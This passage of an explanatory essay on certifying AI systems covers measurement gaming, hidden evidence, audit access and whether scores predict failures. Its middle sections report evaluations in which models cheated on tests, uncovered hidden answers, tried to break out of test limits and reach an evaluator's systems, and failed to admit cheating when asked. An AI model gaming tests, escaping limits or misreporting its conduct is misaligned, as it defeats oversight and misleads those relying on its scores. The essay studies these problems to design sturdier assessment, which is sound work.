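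Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure the neglected work, the weaker the reward for the measured work should be. In some cases, a fixed wage with no reward for performance is best. For a certifier, that would mean lowering the stakes of certification, for example by asking governments not to make the certificate a condition of every public contract. But developers would then also have less reason to improve what the standard measures well.

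Their other remedy is to give easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A standard could require developers to keep a separate team for unexplained failures, with its own budget and no responsibility for the score. An assessor can check that the team exists and that nobody has reassigned its staff. Judging whether the team does good work is much harder, which is why the standard left it out.

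### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Many people summarise such problems as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant requires no bad behaviour, because anyone who selects the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. They call this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but better measurement shrinks it. If a hospital picks the top scorer from 80 systems whose true standings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and assessments have a standard error of 4 points, the winner's true standing will on average be about 3.6 points below its score. With a standard error of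 2 points, the shortfall would be about 1 point.

In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Developers that contain incidents in 30 hours are probably better prepared than those that take 80. But a developer could reduce the time to a few minutes by shutting down the whole service at every alarm, which might leave a hospital without its medication system several times a week. More precise timing would not help. The standard would need to require a separate examination of very high scorers, or stop giving extra points beyond a sensible target.

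The causal variant arises when the regulator's own action breaks the link. Suppose developers who rehearse for incidents have fewer serious failures because careful managers tend both to rehearse and to prevent failures. A certifier notices the pattern and requires everyone to rehearse. Careless developers now rehearse too, but their managers are no more careful, so the certifier can infer less from rehearsals than before. The rehearsals may still do some good, and introducing the requirement for some developers before others would help to show how much.

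Adversarial cases involve someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. If a standard gave points for every fault a developer found and fixed before release, a developer could leave easy faults in early versions to find later. H's coached staff are another example. In such cases the developer adapts to each new rule, so the certifier needs checks that the developer cannot predict.

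### When a product behaves differently under test

In the cases so far, people did the gaming by preparing documents, staff or a model for the assessment. A product can also behave differently when somebody tests it. The best-known example comes from the car industry. Every vehicle sold in the United States must be covered by a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* from CARB, California's air-quality regulator.

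Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in some diesel vehicles that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them, as EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but not on the road. Yacobucci (2015), of the US Congressional Research Service, reports that nearly half a million vehicles emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

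The laboratory readings were accurate, and other competent laboratories would have reproduced them. The certificates failed because the test conditions no longer represented ordinary driving. The discrepancy came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road. A week after formally accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA told all manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for software like Volkswagen's, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

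Volkswagen's cars behaved differently under test because the company had designed them to. An AI system can do something similar without anyone intending it, for example if training rewarded it for completing tasks in any way that worked. The score is misleading in both cases. Legal penalties and signed declarations can deter a dishonest developer, but they do not reveal behaviour the developer has not noticed, so the assessor also has to examine what the system did during the test.

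### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR calls it "cheating" when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or breaking the task's rules. In some runs, the model uncovered hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task.

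METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. Its estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
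| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Each method has a defect. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for finding a flaw in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

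METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This judgement is reasonable, but it shows that a spoiled test can make an independent evaluator more dependent on the developer's evidence.

The cautious way to count cheating for a certificate depends on whether a high score indicates competence or danger. If a hospital wants an agent that can finish long tasks, counting cheating as failure protects the hospital. But if a standard requires stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the same rule could exempt a dangerous model. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours when cheating counts as failure and 71 hours under another rule, so it would need the stronger safeguards only under the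 second. A standard therefore has to set the rule before testing, and the assessor should also report the result under the other rules.

### Cheating across models

Other models have behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an analysis of tests in which models must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system, within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried, unprompted, to go outside those limits in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the analysis covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs.

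In one run, AISI accidentally set up a task that was impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

These figures include failed attempts, so they do not mean that cheating inflated 14.1% of GPT-5.4's results. They are also minimum estimates, because an automated monitor identified the cases and may have missed some. An assessor still cannot safely ignore a 14.1% rate, because if runs are independent, ten of them have a 78% chance of including at least one attempt (1 − 0.859¹⁰).

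AISI found that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. It suspects that training methods matter as well as ability. Two developers' models could therefore have the same true ability but different amounts of inflation in their scores, a combination that is harmful in Frankel and Kartik's model. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two assessors might find different rates for the same system.

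Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models did not consistently acknowledge cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the reasoning they write as they work, often did not mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would break the rules and then took it anyway.

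AISI's staff manually review transcripts for every capability result it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results, but reviewers could have missed some. The reviews also take time, and AISI warns that pressure to keep pace with new releases may make thorough checking difficult.

Adding the rate of detected cheating as an indicator could backfire, because developers can reduce the rate either by training models to follow the rules or by training them, perhaps accidentally, to cheat in ways that monitors miss. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour. It also said it could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate is good evidence of better behaviour only if the assessor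 has separate evidence that its monitor still works, such as results from testing it on planted cases that the developer has never seen.

### Hidden questions, surprise checks and rotating indicators

The simplest defence is to keep test questions secret, but then a developer that fails cannot check whether the questions were fair. Questions also become less secret each time an assessor sends them to a developer's servers, so the certifier has to keep writing new ones. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that hiding material from developers isn't enough if the model can find it during the test.

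Unannounced checks address the Volkswagen problem because they examine the system in ordinary use. If gaming works only in announced assessments, H should score about 71 in those and 59 in a surprise one. But two assessments also differ by chance, with the standard error of 5.7 points calculated earlier. A certifier that flagged drops of more than 9.3 points would catch H about 68% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of honest developers. If one developer in ten gamed like H, about 40% of those flagged would be honest. A flag should therefore lead to closer investigation rather than immediate loss of the certificate.

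Surprise checks are also intrusive. In a hospital, an assessor would need to access real patient records or insert fictional patients without endangering real ones. Conditions vary too, so a low score might come from a busy ward rather than from gaming.

Rotating indicators attempts to solve the multitask problem. If developers do not know which work the assessor will score this year, they have a reason to keep doing all of it. But a system's result can then depend on which indicators are chosen. Suppose the invented standard scores three of its four indicators each year and averages them. System A, which scores 72, 70, 71 and 71, passes whichever indicator is left out. System B, which scores 98, 95, 71 and 20, averages 88 without incident response, 71 without monitoring, 63 without safeguards and 62 without testing, so it passes in two of the four cases.

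Two certificates from different years could therefore be based on different definitions of risk control. A better plan is to score every indicator each year and change the questions or exercises within each one. Developers could not then prepare for just one set of questions, though they would still neglect anything outside the standard.

### Making different versions comparable

New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a 70 on one version may not mean the same as a 70 on another. Exam boards correct for this by equating, or converting scores on different versions of a test to a common scale. One method is to include some of the same questions in both versions. In the simplest design, these questions do not count towards the total and are used only to link the versions.

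Suppose the certifier gets these averages from two years of applicants:

| Applicants | Version used | Average on that version | Average on common items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year one | Version 1 | 72 | 60 |
| Year two | Version 2 | 70 | 66 |

The year-two systems are probably better than the year-one systems, because they scored 6 points higher on identical questions. Their total was slightly lower, probably because they took a harder test. If a point on the common items corresponds to a point on either version, they would have averaged 78 on version 1. They averaged 70 on version 2, so version 2 is 8 points harder and the pass mark should fall from 70 to 62. When the spread of scores also differs between versions, psychometricians adjust for that too, or use item response theory to place all the questions on one scale of difficulty.

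The method depends on the common items staying secret, but they are the ones most likely to leak because the certifier uses them repeatedly. Suppose the year-two systems were no better and scored 6 points higher only because developers had trained on leaked items. Version 2 would then be just 2 points harder, and the right pass mark would be 68. By setting it at 62, the certifier would lower the standard by 6 points for everyone, including developers that never saw the leaked items.

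With few systems to compare, the certifier could also easily mistake a chance difference between the two years' applicants for a change in difficulty. With 12 systems a year and a standard deviation of 10 points on the common items, the difference between the two years' averages has a standard error of about 4 points.

A certifier of AI systems can avoid both problems in a way that exam boards cannot, by storing copies of existing models and running them on both versions of the test. Unlike a pupil, a stored model retains nothing from the first test and does not improve before the second, and it cannot have trained on questions written after it was made. Any consistent difference in its scores must therefore come from the questions. The certifier would need stored models that score near the pass mark, because a model that fails everything gives no information about difficulty. It would have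 to replace these models as systems improved and, for closed models, would also need the developer's permission.

This works for tests of behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. It doesn't work for incident response, because a developer's staff would learn from the first exercise before they took the second. Equating also can't correct for a version that omits incident response altogether, because the two versions then differ in what they cover, not just in difficulty.

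### Who pays the assessor

Most of these defences rely on an assessor that wants to find gaming. An assessor that developers choose and pay may lose customers if it fails too many of them. The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and three other economists. Under the usual arrangement, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

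In the experiment, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors paid from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the change in payment achieved by itself. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI developer's controls, so the inspectors had a clearer standard of accuracy than an AI certifier would.

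If developers don't pay their own assessors, someone else has to. Buyers could pay, but each hospital would prefer to let the others do it. A levy on all developers would avoid this problem, although small firms might struggle to afford it. Random assignment could also send an assessor who knows medical software to a system that writes code.

The form of payment matters too. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that paying workers for each item they produce can increase quantity at the expense of quality. An assessor with a fixed fee per certificate, whoever pays it, has a similar reason to skim transcripts. A bonus for every case of gaming reported would encourage false accusations. Paying assessors for their time and having a second assessor check a random sample of their work avoid both incentives but cost more.

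Even an assessor with no financial tie to the developer can depend on it for access and for permission to publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A certifier that wants independent assessors therefore needs to secure both their pay and their right to publish a failing result.

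## What can be certified when some evidence cannot be seen?

Even an assessor with secure pay and the right to publish can score only what the developer lets it see. Some evidence is unavailable to assessors because of trade secrets, security or patient confidentiality, and some because the developer never collected it. The developer usually has a say in what stays hidden. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

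Gaps in the evidence are rarely random. Suppose developers' monitoring scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only developers scoring above 50 disclose their records. The disclosed scores would average 75 and the hidden ones 25. An assessor who filled each gap with the average disclosed score would overstate the hidden scores by 50 points on average.

A suspicious assessor could give every silent developer a score of 25 instead. Developers whose true scores are between 25 and 50 would then gain by disclosing, which would lower the average of those still silent to 12.5. This would repeat until only the worst stayed silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in 1981. It fails if disclosure is costly or if a good developer might have no evidence to disclose, and both are common in AI. Silence still suggests that a developer is worse than average, but it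 is hard to tell how much worse.

### Zero, omission or a range

Suppose system A's developer refuses to show its monitoring records, and system B's refuses to show anything about incident response. The certifier can count the missing indicator as zero, leave it out and average the rest, or report the range of possible totals:

| Treatment | A, monitoring hidden | B, incident response hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
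| Count it as zero | 53.25, fail | 66, fail |
| Leave it out and rescale | 71, pass | 88, pass |
| Report bounds | 53.25 to 78.25, undecided | 66 to 91, undecided |
| Total with all the evidence | 71 | 71 |

Leaving an indicator out has the same effect as assuming that its hidden score equals the average of the visible ones. That assumption happens to be right for A, but for B it replaces a 20 with an 88. Under this rule, a developer gains by hiding any score below its own average, which is one of the easiest ways to game an index. It could also escape a floor by hiding the indicator the floor applies to.

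If the certifier counts missing indicators as zero, no developer can gain points by hiding one. But zero is a poor estimate of A's monitoring score. A ranking that used that zero would put A, at 53.25, below a system that disclosed every indicator and scored 55 on each.

An assessor can calculate the range of totals that fit the visible evidence without assuming anything about the hidden part. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification. If the hidden indicators carry a share u of the weight and the visible ones average v, the total lies between (1 − u)v and (1 − u)v + 100u. A's visible scores average 71 and a quarter of the weight is hidden, so its total lies between 53.25 and 78.25, a range that includes the pass mark of 70.

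To guarantee a pass, the visible indicators would have to average at least 70 / 0.75 = 93.3. The requirement rises quickly as more of the weight disappears from view:

| Share of weight hidden | Visible average that guarantees a pass | Visible average below which the system must fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 77.8 | 66.7 |
| 25% | 93.3 | 60.0 |
| 30% | 100 | 57.1 |
| 50% | Impossible | 40.0 |

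These figures leave out scoring errors. If each visible indicator has an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier example, a guard band would raise the cut-off to 75.7. With a quarter of the weight hidden, the lower bound cannot exceed 75, so even perfect scores on the other three indicators would not be enough.

Bounds also show which extra evidence would determine whether A passes. A's visible scores add up to 213, and a pass requires 280 across the four indicators, so the assessor needs to learn only whether A's monitoring deserves a score of at least 67.

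Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied how organisations can use existing logs to judge a change to an AI agent, such as a stricter gate, which stops the agent when a monitor rates its next action as too risky. If a log records that a run caused harm but not when, nobody can tell whether the gate would have acted in time to prevent it. In their experiments, the lowest harm rate they could rule out was up to 2.5 times higher when the timing was left out. Collecting more runs with the same gap would not have solved this, so a standard needs to specify, before systems go into use, what developers must record.

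### The AI Pluralism Index

*Measuring What Matters: The AI Pluralism Index* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an index that uses all three treatments. It rates AI producers on how much the people affected by their systems can shape objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. Its four equally weighted pillars are participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. The index accepts only evidence the public can inspect, and its coders can mark an indicator as "Unknown".

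Each producer then has three scores: a lower bound that counts unknowns as 0, a "known-only" score that leaves them out, and an upper bound that counts them as 1. The index also includes coverage, the share of indicators for which the coders found evidence. In the pilot, coverage ranged from about 15% to 40%, with a median near 18%.

OpenAI had a known-only score of 0.32 with about 40% coverage, and Anthropic had 0.20 with about 28%. If coverage was the same in every pillar, OpenAI's overall score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. Because these ranges overlap, the evidence is not enough to establish which company is more pluralistic, even though OpenAI's known-only score is clearly higher.

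Mushkani suggests using the known-only score, alongside the full range, for research and for tracking changes over time. For procurement and safety-critical uses, Mushkani recommends the lower bound, with minimums for the overall score, each pillar and coverage. The lower bound gives credit only for documented practice, so buyers don't have to assume that unseen evidence is favorable.

A coverage minimum adds little when the pass mark is high. If every indicator has equal weight, a lower bound of 0.7 already requires evidence on at least 70% of them. The minimum matters more when the pass mark is low, because a producer could reach 0.3 with full marks on 30% of the indicators and no evidence on the rest.

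The lower bound is also less sensitive to how coders interpret silence. Under the index's general rubric, an item with no verifiable document scores 0, while an unknown counts as missing. Two coders could easily label the same silence differently, which would change the known-only score and the coverage but not the lower bound.

However, the lower bound is only as reliable as the documents it is based on. Mushkani acknowledges that a producer could publish documents without following them, and the AI Safety Index has a similar weakness because it has to rely on official company reports. If A's developer published an impressive monitoring policy that its staff ignored, even the "worst case" would be too high.

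### Estimating risk that nobody has observed

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to support a decision, so a certifier might prefer to estimate the hidden risk. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a way to do this for AI agents in operation. Their rule allows an action x only if

S(x) ≥ B̂(x) + ε

S(x) is an estimate, from the available evidence, of the agent's capacity to act correctly. B̂(x) is an estimated upper bound on the risk that nobody has observed, and ε is a safety margin. B̂(x) adds up three terms:

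- **Uncertainty.** The agent's behaviour may have drifted from its usual pattern, which software can detect by comparing recent actions with earlier ones.
- **Structural bias.** Decisions that look reasonable one at a time may add up to unequal treatment of different groups.
- **Reality gap.** Harmless-looking actions may be dangerous as a sequence.

The paper's example of a reality gap is an attacker who attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 threshold for a second person's approval. A check on individual transfers allows all five, but a check on the sequence blocks the fifth because together they total $24,000.

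Marín and Chaudhary call their rule "a design principle, not a theorem". They chose how to estimate both sides of the inequality, and they have not yet measured how many dangerous actions the system catches or how many harmless ones it blocks. Their settings also seem to conflict with their stated preference for blocking a harmless action over missing a violation, because the reward they use to adjust thresholds penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a miss.

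Their most useful warning for a certifier is that a system without continuous monitoring implicitly sets part of the unobserved risk to zero. Their own estimate can do the same if a danger falls outside its three terms, and they concede that some forms of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, might need an extra term. Manski's bounds, by contrast, hold whatever the hidden evidence contains, but they are often too wide to support a conclusion.

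Testers can also use random sampling to estimate the probability of failure types they have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies upper bounds on this probability. A classic estimate, from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of test sessions. If 12 types each appear once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new type is about 12 / 3,000, or 0.4%.

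To check the bounds, the paper simulates 1,000 evaluations, each drawing 3,000 sessions at random from a set of 4,961 for which the true answer is known. The method does not need a complete list of dangers in advance, but it applies to a hospital only if the test sessions resemble the hospital's own use and the testers recognise failures.

### What a clean record shows

Developers may also point out that their systems have had no serious incidents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of such claims how thoroughly the researchers looked for problems, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

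How much a clean record can show depends on the number of uses. If a system fails in a share p of its uses and the uses are independent, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 uses is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%. The chance is even lower at higher rates, so 300 clean uses support the claim that the rate is no more than about 1%, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 clean uses, the limit is about 0.1%, in line with the 3/n rule mentioned earlier for safety cases.

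A clean test result is much weaker evidence about rare harms than about common ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a benchmark of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. This result is about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps to distinguish the two lower rates. If a harm occurs less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts, even a clean run of 100,000 prompts is less than twice as likely at half that rate as at the full rate.

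The other question is whether anyone would have noticed a failure. If monitoring catches only half of all failures, a system that fails 2% of the time will appear to fail 1% of the time. The upper limit therefore doubles. In general it is about 3 / (n × d), where d is the share of failures that monitoring catches:

| Uses with no detected failure | Share of failures caught | Upper limit on the failure rate |
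| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 2.0% |

Two developers can both truthfully report no known failures even though one's record supports a limit 20 times lower than the other's. A developer with careless monitoring is also more likely to have a clean record, so the invented standard would reward poor monitoring if it gave points for a lack of incidents.

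Animal health authorities allow for imperfect detection when they test whether a country is free from a disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* sets out a testing plan for a viral disease of cattle. A country needs negative results from 106 herds to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3.5% of herds are infected, if the test detects 80% of cases. With a perfect test, it would need 85. In a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, the test detected 59% of cases, and at that rate a country would need 144 herds.

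A certifier can estimate d for an AI system by planting faults and counting how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 10 out of 20, the estimate is 50%, but with so few faults the true share could plausibly be as low as 30%. The limit for 300 clean uses would then be about 3.3% instead of 2%. Real failures may also be harder to spot than planted ones, which would raise the limit further.

The calculation assumes that the uses are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent trials can make a result look much more certain than it is. Similarly, if a hospital runs 3,000 nearly identical prescriptions for 300 patients through system A, the record may provide little more evidence than 300 independent uses would.

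Developers do not always publish enough detail to make these corrections. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines developers' published reports of zero or near-zero results. The OpenAI figure it selected covers repeated attempts at a single task, while the Anthropic figure covers different tasks with 30 attempts at each. The paper adds that a reported 0% does not establish zero failures unless the developer states the number of trials or how it rounded. For example, 14 failures in 3,000 trials round to 0%.

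A similar problem arises when users don't report whether they have had incidents. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries with one where only 10% do. If 100 hospitals use system A and ten confirm that they had no incidents, the clean record covers only those ten. The other 90 may have had no incidents, or they may not have looked for any.

### What assessors can learn with more access

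An assessor with more access has less missing evidence to deal with. The four AI Assurance Levels proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* differ in what the auditor sees and in what could still escape notice. The cost estimates are very uncertain:

| Level | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A few weeks of querying the model from outside, plus limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
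| 2 | Months of work with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Problems in unsampled systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years with full access to models and the authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks by several teams, including of the computing hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

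In January 2026, the paper described Level 1 as achievable, Level 2 as possible within months, and Levels 3 and 4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Under the invented standard, an assessor at Level 1 could test A's behaviour and score the indicators for testing and safeguards, but would have to take the developer's word for most of what it learned about monitoring and incident response. If the certifier gave no credit for unverified statements, half the weight would be hidden and the lower bound could not exceed 50. A certificate of risk control would therefore need something like Level 2, where an auditor can compare written procedures with logs and interview the staff who are supposed to follow them.

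Level 2 auditors would also check that the model they examined is the one in use. Without that check, a developer could submit a cautious version of A for assessment and sell hospitals a different one.

Greater access also makes a failed search for problems more informative. Kaur illustrates this with a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. If the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failed attempt is nine times as likely with a safe system as with an unsafe one. If it succeeded against 85% of safe systems instead of 10%, the ratio would fall to 1.5. Knowing how a safeguard works could help a team find the flaws that separate unsafe systems from safe ones, instead of tricks that work on both.

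### Does lower-bound scoring punish legitimate secrecy?

Some secrecy protects the public. Publishing exactly how a developer's filter detects requests for help with biological weapons would help people get past the filter. An index that counts only public evidence could therefore give a developer 0 for a safeguard that works partly because outsiders do not know the details.

This objection is fair when such an index is used to measure safety, but weaker when it is used to measure pluralism, because people cannot challenge a policy they are not allowed to read. Mushkani excludes documents covered by non-disclosure agreements for this reason, and admits that the index may undercount non-public practices.

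An assessor can examine evidence in confidence, so a certifier of risk control doesn't need to make it public. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests giving each auditor only the access that the job requires. General auditors would read governance documents, while technical evaluators would examine model weights and dangerous-capability tests in a "clean room" with no outside network connection and no way to export data. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that the public could get a redacted report while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, received the full one.

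An assessor could study A's monitoring logs in such a room and publish only the conclusion that monitoring scores at least 67. That would turn an undecided result into a pass without revealing how the monitoring works. Under lower-bound scoring, A's developer would lose points only if it refused to show the logs even on these terms.

The objection still partly holds for small developers. A firm with a good product may be unable to pay $300,000 for an assessment, and a lower-bound score treats evidence the firm cannot afford to produce the same as evidence it wants to hide. The certifier can reduce the cost by asking only for evidence that could change the verdict.

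Some evidence may also be unavailable to any assessor. A's developer might build on another company's model, and that company might refuse access to it. The developer has done nothing wrong, but the hospital still doesn't know how well the model is controlled. Raising the score to be fair to the developer would transfer the risk to patients.

Changing what the certifier reports would be fairer. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence about a company's accounts can issue a disclaimer of opinion instead of declaring the accounts false. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a method that never treats unresolved evidence as safe and records the evidence for each claim separately instead of using a composite score. Srivastava has not yet tested whether this method leads to better decisions.

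Under that approach, the certifier could state that A scored at least 70 on testing, safeguards and incident response, and that nobody had assessed its monitoring. A buyer that relies on the developer to notice failures should wait for evidence on monitoring.

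## Do higher scores go with fewer failures?

A certifier can also check its scores by counting later failures among the systems it has scored. Higher scores should go with fewer failures. If the bar is the same for everyone, systems with the same score should also fail equally often under the same exposure, whoever built them. This second requirement is called predictive invariance. Even an unbiased score can violate it modestly when one group of developers is better on average, but a very large difference in failures at the same score would still be a reason to doubt the certificate.

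### What the test needs

The certifier has to set the scores before the failures happen. If an assessor rescored B after a serious incident, the new score would already reflect the incident, so it couldn't count as having predicted it. The certifier also needs incident records that use the same definitions for every developer, and a measure of use, such as the number of prescriptions each system has checked. If A makes 12 serious errors in 3 million prescriptions and B makes 4 in 500,000, A has three times as many errors but half the error rate.

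Rare failures make the test expensive. Suppose a certifier compares systems from large and small developers that all scored 71, and one group really fails twice as often as the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a conventional 5% significance test, it would have to follow roughly this many systems for a year:

| Systems with a serious failure in a year | Systems needed in each group | Failures expected in total |
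| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 48 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 65 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 | 70 |

When failures are rarer, it takes more systems to collect enough of them, but the number of failures needed changes much less.

A certifier can collect data faster by counting uses. If A makes one serious error in 100,000 uses and B makes two, about 2.4 million independent uses of each would be enough to tell their error rates apart. But that compares only A with B, so the certifier still needs many large and small developers to learn whether a score of 71 means the same thing for both groups in general.

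### Bonds with the same rating

Credit ratings come closest to a full version of this test, because a rating agency grades a bond in advance and everyone can later see whether the borrower defaulted. In 2011 the president of the rating agency S&P told the US House of Representatives that it had always had "one scale" for all types of bond. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund (2017), in *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes*, tested whether ratings are comparable in this way, using data from S&P's competitor Moody's. A summary in the Review of Finance, which published the paper, gives these results, with default rates for 1980 to 2010:

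| Type of bond | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy ratio | Downgrades minus upgrades, A-rated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate | 0.51% | 0.40 | 12% |
| Municipal | 0% | 0.44 | −48% |
| Sovereign | 0% | 0.36 | −18% |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | 0.30 | −2% |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 | 36% |

Structured finance products bundle loans, such as mortgages, and give investors claims on the repayments. A-rated structured products defaulted about 53 times as often as A-rated corporate bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, structured products also tended to have higher ratings than corporate bonds. Under Millsap's assumptions, if a score is unbiased, the group with the higher average score cannot fail more often than the other group at the same score.

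The accuracy ratio measures how well ratings put bonds in order of risk. It is 0 if they do no better than chance, and it rises as defaults concentrate among the lowest-rated bonds. S&P Global reports that its ratings of US companies had a one-year Gini ratio, a similar measure, of 86.2% in 2024 and 80.7% on average since 1981. Ratings can order bonds well within each type without being comparable across types. An AI index could likewise rank medical assistants and coding agents correctly within each group, even if a score of 71 meant a much higher failure rate for one group than for the other.

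The last column helps where defaults are too rare to compare. No A-rated municipal or sovereign bond defaulted (the municipal data were only a sample), but the municipal bonds had far more upgrades than downgrades, which suggests that Moody's had rated them too harshly. Upgrades are weaker evidence than defaults because they are the agency's own later opinions. An AI certifier could similarly count near misses when failures are too rare to compare.

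Many structured products failed together when the American housing market collapsed, so the agencies may have been unlucky. But Cornaggia and colleagues found that differences in later rating changes remained after they controlled for when each bond was issued. These differences were largest in 2007–10 but also appeared in other years. Failures of AI systems could cluster in the same way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect many certified systems in the same year.

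Cornaggia and colleagues attribute the differences to the agencies' incentives as well as to the bonds' risks. Issuers pay for their own ratings, and the most generous ratings went to the types of bond that earned the agencies the most. In 2005, structured finance brought in 2.5 times as much rating revenue as corporate bonds. Municipal and sovereign bonds are also opaque but showed the least bias, which counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that complex products are harder to rate. An auditor could check an AI certifier for the same problem by testing whether systems from the certifier's most lucrative customers fail more often than others with the same score.

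### Injuries at certified workplaces

The evidence from workplace safety is more encouraging. OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it required certain processes but set no limit on bad outcomes, so an organisation could in principle earn a certificate through good paperwork alone.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records for 1995 to 2016, from some of the world's largest certifiers, with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces. They found that certified American workplaces tended to be safer, partly because the workplaces that adopted the standard already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification also reduced the total number of cases by an estimated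 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by an estimated 24%.

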